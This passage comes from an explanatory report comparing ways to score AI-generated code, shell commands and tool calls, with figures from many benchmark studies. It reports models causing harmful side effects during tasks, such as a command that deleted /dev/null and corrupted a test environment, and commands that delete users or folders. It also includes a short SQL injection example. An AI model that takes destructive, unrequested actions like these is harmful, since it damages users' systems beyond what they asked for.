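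Evaluators should also report results separately for each type of action. Suppose a system makes 9,500 balance checks and 500 payments with no critical errors. The upper bound on the critical error rate is 0.03% for all the calls together but 0.6% for the payments alone. The second figure is the relevant one for money sent to the wrong person, because a balance check can't cause that error. Success rates can also vary between types of work. On tasks set by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail runs but only 50% of travel booking runs.

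*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping such results separate rather than combining them into one score, and setting a minimum for each before testing. Lonkar proposes a similar rule for critical errors, under which a system fails if the upper bound is above a fixed limit, however good its average is. With a limit of 0.1%, A would fail and B would pass. With only 1,000 test calls, B would fail too, because the upper bound would be 0.3% even if B made no critical errors.

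## Does closeness to a reference show that code works?

Code is hard to grade against a reference answer because there are many correct ways to write most programs, and a wrong program can differ from a correct one by a single symbol. This Python function checks whether a text reads the same in both directions, like "level":

```
def is_palindrome(text):
    for i in range(len(text)):
        if text[i] != text[len(text) - 1 - i]:
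            return False
    return True
```

A palindrome checker can compare each letter with the one at the same distance from the other end and return False if any pair differs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) compares two other versions with this function. Swapping `!=` and `==` leaves the code 99% similar to the original on the surface, but changes its answer on essentially every test input. A one-line version that compares the text with its own reverse is only 48% similar to the original, but gives the same answer every time.

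Ideally, an evaluator would check that the output and the reference answer behave the same way on every input. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no program can decide this for all pairs of programs. Evaluators therefore have to use weaker checks, such as comparing the text or running both programs on some inputs.

### Edit similarity of right and wrong code

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2022) directly tests edit similarity. The researchers trained two models to turn English descriptions into short pieces of code in Python and assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions. They then checked by hand whether each output performed the described task.

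| | Assembly | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 53% | 59% |
| Mean edit similarity of correct outputs | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mean edit similarity of wrong outputs | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Correct outputs identical to the reference answer | 79% | 43% |

Correct code was clearly closer to the reference answer on average, so edit similarity gives some indication of correctness. It was also much fairer than exact match, which rejected more than half of the correct Python. But mean similarity over all outputs was about 0.8 in both languages, and reading this as the share of working code would have overestimated that share by more than 20 percentage points.

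Edit similarity could badly misjudge single outputs. In one example, the code should check that a number is odd, but a one-character change makes it check that the number is even. The edit similarity is still 0.94. In another, code that correctly copies a value from one part of the processor to another scores only 0.31 because it uses different instructions from the reference.

This test probably favored edit similarity. The models were trained on the same collection of code that supplied the reference answers, so they could pick up its style. The snippets were also very short, averaging about 5 tokens in assembly and 12 in Python, which left little room for an approach different from the reference.

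*Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (2023) also found that edit distance and exact match agreed with human verdicts better than other measures of textual similarity. But a method called ACCA, which compares what the programs do, agreed with those verdicts much better than either, with an average correlation of 0.84.

Edit similarity does much worse when the wrong programs differ only slightly from correct ones. Dristi and Dwyer built a benchmark of 3,117 pairs of Python programs. In 2,652 of them, a tool had made a small change to a correct program, such as deleting an arithmetic operator. In the other 465, one program was a faster version of the other, usually written by GPT-4. They ran both programs in each pair on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted how often the results matched.

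| Second program in the pair | Mean surface similarity | Matching results |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to the code | 0.922 | 9.3% |
| Faster version | 0.644 | 98.5% |

Surface similarity here is the average of edit similarity and structural similarity. Neither can exceed 1, so the mean edit similarity of the slightly changed programs must have been at least 0.84, although they rarely gave the right result. Dristi and Dwyer chose these pairs to be difficult, so the table doesn't measure how often models make such errors, but it does show that programs with these errors can still score high.

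### BLEU and CodeBLEU

Much of the research on this question concerns two related scores, BLEU and CodeBLEU. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of words or symbols that an output shares with the reference answer. CodeBLEU also gives extra weight to the programming language's keywords and compares the programs' structure and how data moves between their variables.

Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, tested both scores on decompilation, translating low-level code back into a higher-level form. They used a tool to generate random C programs that each calculate a checksum, a number that depends on the program's intermediate results. A model from Meta translated the compiled programs, and the researchers recompiled and ran its translations. A translation passed if its checksum matched the original. They also measured how similar the recompiled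 code was to the original compiled code.

| Compiler setting | Score | Mean, passed | Mean, failed | Correlation with passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | BLEU, single symbols | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| No optimisation | BLEU, runs of up to four | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| No optimisation | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Full optimisation | BLEU, single symbols | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
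| Full optimisation | BLEU, runs of up to four | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Full optimisation | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The scores of passing and failing translations overlapped almost completely. Translations with a BLEU score above 0.9 often failed, and those below 0.7 often passed. Without optimisation, failing translations were slightly more similar to the original than passing ones on two of the three scores. These results come from a single run of one model on random programs, which don't look much like code people write, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere.

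To find the cause, Dristi and Dwyer took 1,000 pairs of programs that do the same thing, one slow and one fast. A score that measured behaviour would be the same for every pair, however different the two programs looked. Instead, CodeBLEU had a correlation of 0.87 with surface similarity. Part of this correlation is expected, because CodeBLEU and their measure of surface similarity both compare program structure. But CodeBERTScore, which compares programs using a language model's internal representations, had a correlation of 0.88. CodeScore, a model trained to predict the results of running code, had the lowest correlation, at 0.35.

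They also found that an easy test can make these scores look good. CodeBLEU averaged 0.49 for pairs of equivalent programs and 0.17 for pairs of programs written for different problems, so it seemed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. When the researchers replaced the unrelated programs with slightly altered ones that never gave the right result, the average for incorrect programs rose to 0.97.

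### Ranking models

The best evidence in favour of similarity scores comes from comparing whole models. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, gave six models 1,651 programming problems and asked for five solutions to each. They ran the solutions on tests and also calculated CodeBLEU, using the closest of up to 250 reference answers per problem. They found that CodeBLEU was broadly in line with correctness at the level of models, though they warn that it can't replace running the code. Here are their results for two of the languages:

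| Model | Java: tests passed | Java: CodeBLEU | Python: tests passed | Python: CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69% | 0.61 | 70% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 0.62 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 43% | 0.58 | 44% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41% | 0.57 | 41% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 36% | 0.56 | 36% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 35% | 0.54 | 38% | 0.49 |

CodeBLEU ranks the two strongest models highest in both languages. But in Java it puts GPT-4.1-mini second, even though its test pass rate was 10 percentage points higher than the other model's. In Python, it ranks Qwen2.5 14B above Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which passed more tests. Broad agreement with the test results is fairly easy to reach when there are only six models and the top two are far ahead of the rest.

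A score can rank models fairly well even if it is nearly useless for a single output, because random variation tends to average out over many outputs. Suppose working programs have a mean similarity of 0.80 and broken ones 0.75, as with CodeBLEU on the optimised code in the decompilation test. Suppose also that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. A random working program then scores higher than a random broken one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

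If two models each produce 1,600 outputs, one right 70% of the time and the other 40%, their expected average scores are 0.785 and 0.770. The gap is only 0.015, but chance typically moves it by about 0.005, so the better model scores higher more than 99% of the time.

This works only if both models write in a style equally close to the reference answers. If the better model's style lowers its score by 0.02 on every output, right or wrong, it will usually come second, and a larger test set will make the wrong ranking look more certain. The same problem affects comparisons between languages. GPT-4.1-mini passed 70% of tests in Python and 68% in C++, but its CodeBLEU score was lower in Python, at 0.58 against 0.65. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Python allows more ways to write the same thing, and partly because they had more reference answers in C++.

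CodeBLEU can also miss improvements. When Nogueira and colleagues gave the models feedback on failed solutions and up to two chances to fix them, the share of tests passed rose by an average of five points. CodeBLEU scores barely changed, because many of the fixes were as small as adding a missing import, the line that loads a library.

### Running the code

The main alternative is to run the output and check the result, which is called execution-based evaluation. Shell commands show its value well because they are short and several quite different commands can often do the same job.

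Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2024), in *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation*, wrote 125 tests for commands and scripts that fix computer systems. One task was to list the files ending in ".dat" from smallest to largest, and a model wrote:

```
ls -lh *.dat | sort -k5
```

This command can put the files in the wrong order, though it looks right. The first half lists the files with their sizes, and the second half sorts the list by its fifth column, which contains the sizes. But the "h" makes `ls` print sizes in a readable form, such as "3.0K" or "20M", and `sort` treats them as text, so a 20-megabyte file can come before a 3-kilobyte one. Changing `-k5` to `-hk5` makes `sort` interpret the units. The wrong command is therefore only one edit in 24 characters from a correct one, a normalised edit distance of 0.042.

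For another task, creating a 512-kilobyte file, the models found five different correct commands. Two of them are `truncate -s 512k data.dat` and `head -c 512K /dev/zero > data.dat`. They are 21 edits apart, a distance of 0.64, and ANLS would give either one 0 if the other were the reference.

*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how well different methods recognise equivalent commands, using 300 pairs of commands that do the same thing and 300 pairs that don't.

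| Method | Equivalent pairs recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 39% | 69% |
| GPT-4 reads the commands | 51% | 76% |
| Run the commands and compare the words in their output | 65% | 82% |
| Compare the commands with an embedding model, without running them | 88% | 85% |
| Run the commands and let GPT-4 compare the results | 91% | 95% |

An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. It did surprisingly well here without running any commands, but the test was easy. The researchers made the 300 non-equivalent pairs by matching each command with the answer to a different task, so few if any were near misses like the `sort` command. An embedding model might well accept a command with one wrong flag. Running the command on suitable test files would expose the error.

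### The limits of running code

Running the code lets us compare results instead of program text, but results can also differ harmlessly. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both print the space that a folder takes up, but in different units. Westenfelder and colleagues therefore use a language model to compare the results, which takes more computing and adds some random variation to the verdicts.

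Tests can also fail a correct answer. Vo and colleagues asked models for a command that numbers the lines of a file. One model's command numbered them but saved the result to a new file instead of printing it, and the evaluator marked it wrong. Vo and colleagues count this as an evaluator error, though a user who didn't want an extra file might disagree.

Side effects are a more serious problem, because a command can do its job and also do damage. When Westenfelder and colleagues asked for a command that removes empty folders, a small model wrote one, then added `rm -f /dev/null`. This deletes a special file that programs use to discard unwanted output, and it corrupted the test environment. A test that only checked whether the empty folders were gone might have missed this. Vo and colleagues therefore record every change to the files and fail any command that makes an unexpected change.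 But this only reveals damage that is possible in the test environment, so `rm -rf /build` would look harmless if there were no `/build` folder.

Evaluators also need a sandbox, because models sometimes write commands that delete users or whole folders. Each test needs its own files and settings, and someone has to check them. Westenfelder and colleagues spent more than 100 hours on their test set. When they checked an earlier benchmark of 224 commands, they found that 113 were duplicates or had errors, such as a missing file or a reference answer that didn't do the task. Comparing text takes much less work, but it would not have fixed the wrong reference answers.

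Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that code is correct either. HumanEval, a popular set of Python problems, had an average of 9.6 tests per problem. *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version has 764.1, and that some programs that passed the original tests fail the new ones. Nogueira and colleagues checked their own tests by making small changes to correct Python programs. The tests caught 88.6% of the changes on average. Some of the rest may have been harmless, but others were probably bugs that the tests would also miss in a model's code.

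Security faults are especially easy to miss because they often need an input that no ordinary user would type. Suppose a model writes a function that looks up a customer's orders by building this database query:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

The function passes tests that use names like "Ana" and "Bergen". But if an attacker enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, the condition becomes true for every row and the function returns everyone's orders. A test with the surname "O'Brien" would reveal the fault, because the apostrophe breaks the query, but somebody has to think of writing it. Random inputs may not help if the generator only produces letters.

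### Measuring the size of a change

Edit distance is more useful for questions about the text itself, such as how much work a programmer has to do to fix or review code. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 professional programmers to rate code from five models. The programmers found 42% of the outputs that failed their tests at least somewhat useful, often because the code was easy to fix. A score that combined test results with edit similarity correlated 14% more strongly with these ratings than test results alone did.

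But edit similarity alone was a weaker guide to the effort of fixing the code (a correlation of 0.48) than whether the code passed its tests (0.62). The sample may have affected this result, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately included many problems on which the two measures disagreed. The use of a reference answer is also a likely cause, because a model that takes a different approach and makes one small mistake may produce code that is far from the reference but very close to working.

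*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) uses edit distance to estimate how much repair wrong code needed. In 17 cases, the model had taken a different approach from the reference answer, so one of the researchers wrote a correct solution that followed the model's approach and measured the distance to that instead. This is fairer, but it takes too much work for a large test set.

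Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoid the problem by starting with correct code. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 Python functions and kept only the functions that then failed their tests. This means they know a minimal repair for each one, which is to undo the bugs. They then ask a model to fix the function and calculate how much it changed beyond that:

```
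excess = d(model's version, broken code) - d(minimal repair, broken code)
```

Here d is the edit distance in tokens, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose one token in a 100-token function is wrong. The minimal repair has a d of 0.01. If a model fixes the bug but replaces 20 tokens in total, its d is 0.20 and the excess is 0.19.

Zhu and colleagues mostly calculate the excess only for repairs that pass the tests, so they don't rely on edit distance to show whether the code works. In one case, changing one line was enough to fix the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both fixes passed the same five tests.

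The measure agrees well with human judgement. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review about 95% of the time. CodeBLEU was less suitable. In two examples, it favoured a repair that rewrote whole statements over one that made fewer changes but renamed some variables.

Some repairs with a large excess are reasonable. One person checked 100 working repairs with a high excess and judged that 79 contained unnecessary changes, 17 were reasonable alternatives and four were unclear. Asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, across 50 combinations of models and settings. The share of functions fixed also rose by 2.3 percentage points.

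Measuring the size of a change can also help reviewers find changes in behavior that tests miss. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 examine 530 repairs that passed every test but had a very high excess. It labeled about 35% of them as changing what the function returned or its side effects. Other models agreed only moderately on this label, so the figure is rough. Still, a reviewer with limited time could sensibly start with the largest rewrites.

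A small change can still break code. The 400 broken functions had an average edit distance of only 0.017 from the correct code, and all of them failed their tests.

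## How are tool calls scored, and which errors get through?

A tool call is easier to grade than a program because an evaluator can check the tool, the arguments and their values one at a time. Suppose a user writes "Pay Ana 100 euros from my main account on 7 December", and the model responds with this call:

```
{"name":"pay","arguments":{"recipient":"ann","amount":100,
"currency":"EUR","date":"2026-12-07","account":"main"}}
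```

The tool and four of the five arguments are right, but the money goes to Ann. Written on one line, the call has 113 characters and only one is wrong, so its normalised edit distance is 1/113, or about 0.009.

### Five checks

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Was a call needed? | The user asks how payments work, and the model makes one |
| Is it the right tool? | The model calls "request_money" instead of "pay" |
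| Are the argument names and types valid? | The model writes "to" instead of "recipient", or "a hundred" instead of 100 |
| Are the values right? | The model pays Ann |
| Is the order right? | The model pays before it looks up the account number |

The software usually rejects an invalid name or type, as it does a missing brace, but it accepts a wrong value of the right type.

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) apply the first four checks in a fixed order and then run the call. They also try to find where each failure began, because a wrong argument can result from an earlier mistake. For example, a model that picks the wrong tool will often fill in arguments that suit that tool. On 30 tasks with confusing requests, GPT-5.4-mini still got 21 right when told to reason step by step about the arguments, because the problem was its choice of tool. On 30 other tasks with disguised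 tool names, adding familiar names raised its score from 21 to 30.

### Where benchmarks use edit distance

Most tool-call benchmarks don't use edit distance for any of the five checks. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) parses each call into a syntax tree and compares that with the reference answer, so extra spaces don't matter. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) describes how BFCL and three other popular benchmarks work. The latest version of BFCL also checks a simulated system's state after the calls. τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, checks a database and what the agent told the customer. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas use a language model as a judge.

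Where edit distance is used, it mostly compares the order of the calls. *GRAFT* (2026) treats each tool name as a symbol and divides the distance between the two sequences by the longer length. *CostBench* (2025) does the same with tool calls as symbols. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the distance between tool names to compare repeated runs of one agent, and compares the arguments separately. A sequence of tool names doesn't include the recipient of a payment, so paying Ann instead of Ana leaves the distance at 0.

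*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) does compare arguments. Part of its training reward is e^(−d), where d is a weighted edit distance between the agent's calls and the reference calls. Calling the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5 to d, while a different, missing or extra call adds 1. Paying Ann instead of Ana would therefore score higher (e^(−0.5), or 0.61) than paying Ana correctly after an unnecessary balance check (e^(−1), or 0.37). This term is only a quarter of the reward, and the largest term also checks arguments. The tools in the training tasks only did arithmetic, so no argument was more dangerous than another, but using the scheme for payments would require different weights.

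### Strict and partial scoring

*PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 3,000 requests in Chinese. Of these, 2,500 needed at least one call and 500 were traps, where the model should have avoided a particular tool or made no call at all. A request that needs a call counts as correct only if the model calls every required tool and gets every argument right. A judge, GPT-5.2, compares the arguments with the reference answer by meaning, so it can accept a date in another format.

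| Model | Fully correct | Missed a tool | Wrong argument | Wrong argument, if no tool was missed | Fell for a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 28% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 26% | 33.2% |

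The fifth column is derived from the two before it. GPT-5.4 has the lowest overall rate of wrong arguments, but only because it so often missed a tool. When it called every tool, it got an argument wrong about a quarter of the time.

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) gives partial credit instead. The system generates test scenarios from descriptions of tools, and a judge scores the calls in each scenario on whether a tool was needed, which tools the model chose, their order and their arguments. The argument score averages six sub-scores, for completeness, names, values, types, formats and relevance. To keep the average from hiding a serious mistake, the researchers tell the judge to give nearly zero for types, formats and relevance whenever it scores the values at 3 out of 10 or lower.

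For the payment to Ann, completeness and names would each score 1. If the judge gives 0 for values and applies the rule, the other three sub-scores also fall to about 0, so the argument score is 2/6, or 0.33. Order doesn't count when there is only one call, so the overall score is (1 + 1 + 0.33)/3, or 0.78.

But the judge might give 8 out of 10 because four of the five values are right. Then the rule doesn't apply, the argument score is 0.97 and the overall score is 0.99.

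| Method | Score for paying Ann |
|---|---|
| Tool name only | 1 |
| Edit similarity | 0.99 |
| Agent Seer, if the judge gives 8/10 for values | 0.99 |
| Share of arguments that are right | 0.80 |
| Agent Seer, if the judge gives 0/10 for values | 0.78 |
| PluginEval | Fail |

The second judgement seems to be much more common. The judge took off marks for values in 240 of the 391 records that Karumuri and colleagues scored, but for types in only 46. The rule lowers both scores, so it applied to at most 46 of the 240. Many of the others may have been minor errors, but the results don't show how many.

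Even when the rule applies, a call that sends money to the wrong person gets a fairly good score of 0.78. The researchers also tried taking the lowest of the four dimensions instead of the average, which would give this call 0.33. This lowered the mean over all their scenarios from 0.91 to 0.78 but barely changed the ranking of the seven tool collections they tested. Using the lowest score would make a big difference to anyone with a fixed pass mark.

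Strict scoring is better for payments, because a mostly correct payment is not acceptable. Partial scores are more useful for finding what a model needs to improve, and PluginEval provides some of this benefit by reporting the type of each error. But these types don't reflect how harmful an error is, since paying the wrong person and choosing the wrong currency both count as "incorrect values".

### Extra calls and arguments

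Strict rules can also miss tool calls that nobody asked for. In PluginEval, a request that needs a call fails if a required tool is missing or an argument is wrong, but the definition of success doesn't mention extra calls. A model that paid Ana correctly and then closed the user's account would seem to pass. *ToolLIFT* (2026) has a similar gap in its first stage of scoring, which accepts any output that contains a match for each reference call.

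Extra arguments can also get through. *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of evaluation tools, offers three ways to compare arguments. One requires the arguments to be equal, one requires every reference argument but allows extra ones, and one ignores arguments altogether. The second is sensible when the extras are harmless settings. But if the payment tool has an optional "repeat" argument, a call that adds "repeat":"monthly" would still pass, even though it turns one payment into a series.

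This is the same kind of mistake as the extra "~/" in the command that wiped a user's Mac. Evaluators can catch it by failing any call or argument they haven't explicitly allowed, though they then have to list the harmless extras.

### Models as judges

Unlike exact match, a judge can accept "7 December" for "2026-12-07", but it can also accept a wrong value. Xu and colleagues asked three people to check 100 outputs that their judge had marked as correct, and the reviewers agreed with the judge on 95, 99 and 95 of them. That is accurate enough to compare models that fail a third of the time, but not to measure an overpayment rate of one in 1,000, because the judge's mistakes could outnumber the overpayments.

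A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on the text it is shown. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied seven models that use the conversation and earlier tool results to judge whether an argument is right. Developers often cut long results short to save space. In one test, the researchers put the right value in a list with seven wrong ones and showed the judge only the first 1,000 characters. When the right value was visible, the four judges tested ranked right values above wrong ones between 92% and nearly 100% of the time. When the right value came after the cut and a wrong one was still visible, they did so only 40% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If an address book lists Ann before the cut and Ana, the right contact, after it, such a judge may well rank Ann higher.

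When three of these judges could also read the full history, they ranked the values correctly at least 98% of the time. Another solution was to have a second model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write down what the value should be. This raised the accuracy of all four judges above 98%. But a judge may follow a misleading hint just as readily. When Ma and colleagues added passages that contained the proposed value, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, while the largest judge accepted only two.

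Scores from a judge can also change from one run to the next. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same set-up and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. They propose a benchmark in which ordinary code first checks facts, such as whether a record changed, and a judge then assesses only matters like the quality of the agent's explanation. The judge can't overrule a failed check. ToolLIFT instead has a model review arguments that failed the exact comparison. The model can accept harmless differences in format, but it might also accept "ann" as a spelling mistake.

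### When a misheard word changes the action

Voice assistants are a good test of how much a small edit can matter, because speech-recognition software sometimes gets a word wrong before the model sees the request. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) studied 594 spoken requests in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, of which 540 needed one tool call and 54 needed none. Given correct transcripts, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, responded correctly 82.3% of the time. This fell to between 71.9% and 74.9% with transcripts from three speech recognisers, which made only six to eight word errors per 100 words.

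The researchers then took 210 of the requests and made seven copies of each, with one edit to a different kind of word in each copy. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, changing "the" to "a" and changing "22" to "32" each give a word-level edit distance of 1. The correct action was still the one the user originally asked for.

| Word changed | Right action became wrong | Wrong action became right | Net loss in accuracy (points) |
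|---|---|---|---|
| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Word that shows what the user wants done | 30 | 4 | 12.4 |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 |
| Negation, such as "not" | 58 | 4 | 25.7 |

A changed negation did about nine times as much damage as a changed function word. The results were similar with Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. It is odd that changed numbers didn't do even more damage, since a model given "32" normally can't infer that the user said "22". The right value may have been clear from another part of some requests.

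Wang and colleagues also tested how well facts about an edit predict whether the action will go wrong. They measured how often a predictor ranks a harmful edit above a harmless one; guessing would score 50%. A predictor based on edit distance, the type of edit, and the length and source of the request scored 62%. Successively adding two measures of meaning, whether the word was important, and the kind of word raised this to 70%, 73% and 78%. The 62% figure comes from a slightly unfair test of edit distance, because every copy had just one edit and the distance could vary only with length.

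The action went wrong in 48% of the real transcripts with a negation error, 34% of those with a number error and 9% of those with a function-word error. A transcript could contain several errors, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of each one. The recordings were also synthetic speech in English. Still, the controlled edits are strong evidence that the kind of word that is wrong matters much more than the number of wrong words.

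### Early mistakes in a chain

A wrong value in one call can spoil all the calls that depend on it. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured this with chains of up to eight calls. Each tool does a hidden calculation on a number and returns the result. The model must pass that result to the next tool, which it chooses according to whether the number is even or odd.

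The researchers scored every step twice, once with a correct history of earlier steps and once with the model's own earlier results. On chains of six calls, Llama-3.1-8B got 57.2% of steps right with a correct history but only 17.9% with its own, a relative drop of 69% due to its earlier mistakes. Another small model, allam-2-7b, had a 68% drop. Larger models did much better, and qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 steps, so these losses don't apply to tool-using models in general.

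Much of the loss comes from the scoring rule. Suppose the model should pass even numbers to tool A and odd numbers to tool B, and the first number is 10. Tool A would return 23, so the reference answer for the next step is tool B with 23. But the model wrongly starts with tool B, which returns 31. It then correctly passes 31 to tool B, because 31 is odd. Exact match marks this second call wrong because the reference answer has 23. The model was never given 23 and can't work it out, because tool A's calculation is hidden.

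Under this rule, none of the 869 steps that followed a mistake scored as correct. Noorain and colleagues point out that a model that tries to correct itself would get the same result as one that never does. They then rescored the same outputs, giving credit for any call that continued correctly from the number the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier mistake lowered the chance of a correct step by 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for allam-2-7b, instead of 100%. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the tasks are artificial. With real tools, an agent can often look up the right value again.

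Under the new rule, a high score no longer means that the task succeeded, a drawback the researchers acknowledge. An agent that pays Ann and then emails an accurate receipt for that payment gets credit for the email. Evaluators need both scores to know where an agent went wrong and whether it completed the task.

Edit distance over the calls can penalise an agent for correcting its mistake. Suppose the reference sequence is to look up an account, pay Ana and send a receipt. One agent pays Ann instead of Ana, which is one substitution in three calls, or 0.33. Another also pays Ann, but notices, cancels the payment, pays Ana and sends the receipt. That is two insertions in five calls, or 0.40. The second agent gets the worse score even though it is the only one that paid Ana.

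### Irreversible mistakes, alternatives and wrong references

Exact match gives the same 0 to a harmless mistake and an irreversible one. An agent that looks up Ann's address instead of Ana's can look again, but if it pays Ann instead of Ana, it may never get the money back. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses this distinction to save money by letting a cheaper model search and read freely and using a stronger model only before an action that changes something. This is another reason to report results separately for each type of action, as a first step towards weighting errors by severity.

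A check of the final answer can miss irreversible effects too. *UndoBench* (2026) describes an agent that sends a request, gets no clear reply and sends it again. If the first request went through, a customer could pay twice, even though the agent's final message looks right. An agent that stopped safely to avoid this might fail the test for not finishing.

As with code, a task often has more than one correct solution. An agent might look up the exchange rate before or after the account balance, but a fixed sequence accepts only one order. AuditKIT allows a reference answer to list several valid routes and scores the output against the closest one. It warns that such scores are optimistic, because the program uses the output to choose the route. Checking the final state of a database avoids the question of order, but can still fail an agent over a harmless difference in a record.

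The reference answers can also be wrong. Reviewers of PluginEval found problems in 3% to 4% of a sample. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system that chooses which model should handle a request, reports wrong functions and values in an existing set of 506 test conversations. GPT-5 flagged suspicious reference answers, and a person decided on each correction.

To measure how much such problems matter in practice, Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 results from the four benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%), including both correct outputs that had failed and incorrect outputs that had passed. The researchers were also introducing their own benchmark, so they had some interest in finding faults, but even half that rate of disagreement would be far higher than the error rates that matter for payments.

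A wrong reference answer is most dangerous when a model makes the same mistake. If the reference answer for a payment to Ana mistakenly says "ann", a call that pays Ann has an edit distance of 0 and passes exact match, while a call that correctly pays Ana fails.

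## Does comparing fields or trees instead of characters help?

Many structured outputs are nested, and a character comparison ignores this. Most tool-call benchmarks check arguments one by one, which gets harder when a value is itself an object or a list. Evaluators can instead treat the whole output as a tree.

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings that turn one tree into another. Deleting a node moves its children up to its parent, and inserting a node does the reverse.

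### Three changes to a payment

Here is a payment in JSON, followed by its tree:

```
{"to":{"name":"Ana","city":"Oslo"},"memo":"rent"}

{ }
|-- to
|    `-- { }
|         |-- name -- Ana
|         `-- city -- Oslo
`-- memo -- rent
```

The tree has nine nodes: two objects, four keys and three values. It is drawn as in *JEDI* (Hütter, Augsten and colleagues, 2022), which defines an edit distance for JSON. The keys of a JSON object have no order, but the items of an array do, and the JEDI distance accounts for both. Older methods treat all children as ordered or all as unordered.

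| Change | Output | Character edits | Tree edits, all order counts | Tree edits, JEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys reordered | `{"to":{"city":"Oslo","name":"Ana"},"memo":"rent"}` | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Field moved | `{"to":{"name":"Ana"},"city":"Oslo","memo":"rent"}` | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong value | `{"to":{"name":"Ann","city":"Oslo"},"memo":"rent"}` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The moved field takes only two character edits because just one brace changes place. In the tree, it takes four edits because "city" and "Oslo" must each be deleted from one parent and inserted under another.

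If key order counts, reordering the keys adds as much to the distance as misplacing the city, and four times as much as paying the wrong person. Sorting the keys alphabetically before the comparison would also reduce the first row to 0, though a misspelt key could then move to a different position and add to the distance.

Ignoring order makes the distance harder to compute. Hütter and colleagues proved that finding the smallest JSON distance is NP-hard if any combination of edits is allowed, so there is probably no fast method that always works. They rule out edits that take nested objects apart and recombine the pieces, which makes the problem manageable and gives more sensible matches.

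Whether order should count is less clear for arrays. *Tree edit distance for hierarchical data compatible with HMIL paradigm* (2022) treats them as unordered, which suits a shopping list but not a list of commands such as "back up" and "delete". Drchal's *Object Aligner* (2026) describes a scoring program that lets the evaluator choose whether order counts for each list.

Two correct outputs can number the same people differently, and a plain field comparison then marks every reference to those numbers as wrong. Drchal's program avoids this by first matching the numbers in one output to those in the other. This matching is safe only for numbers that the model makes up, since a bank account number has to be exactly right.

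Comparing trees still counts some harmless differences as edits. Hütter and colleagues give two descriptions of the same film that are five edits apart, partly because one uses the key "title" and the other "name". *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares hierarchies of research topics, gives a relabelling a smaller penalty when the two labels are similar. That is reasonable for topic headings but much less so for payees, because different payees can have similar names.

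### Lessons from syntactic parsers

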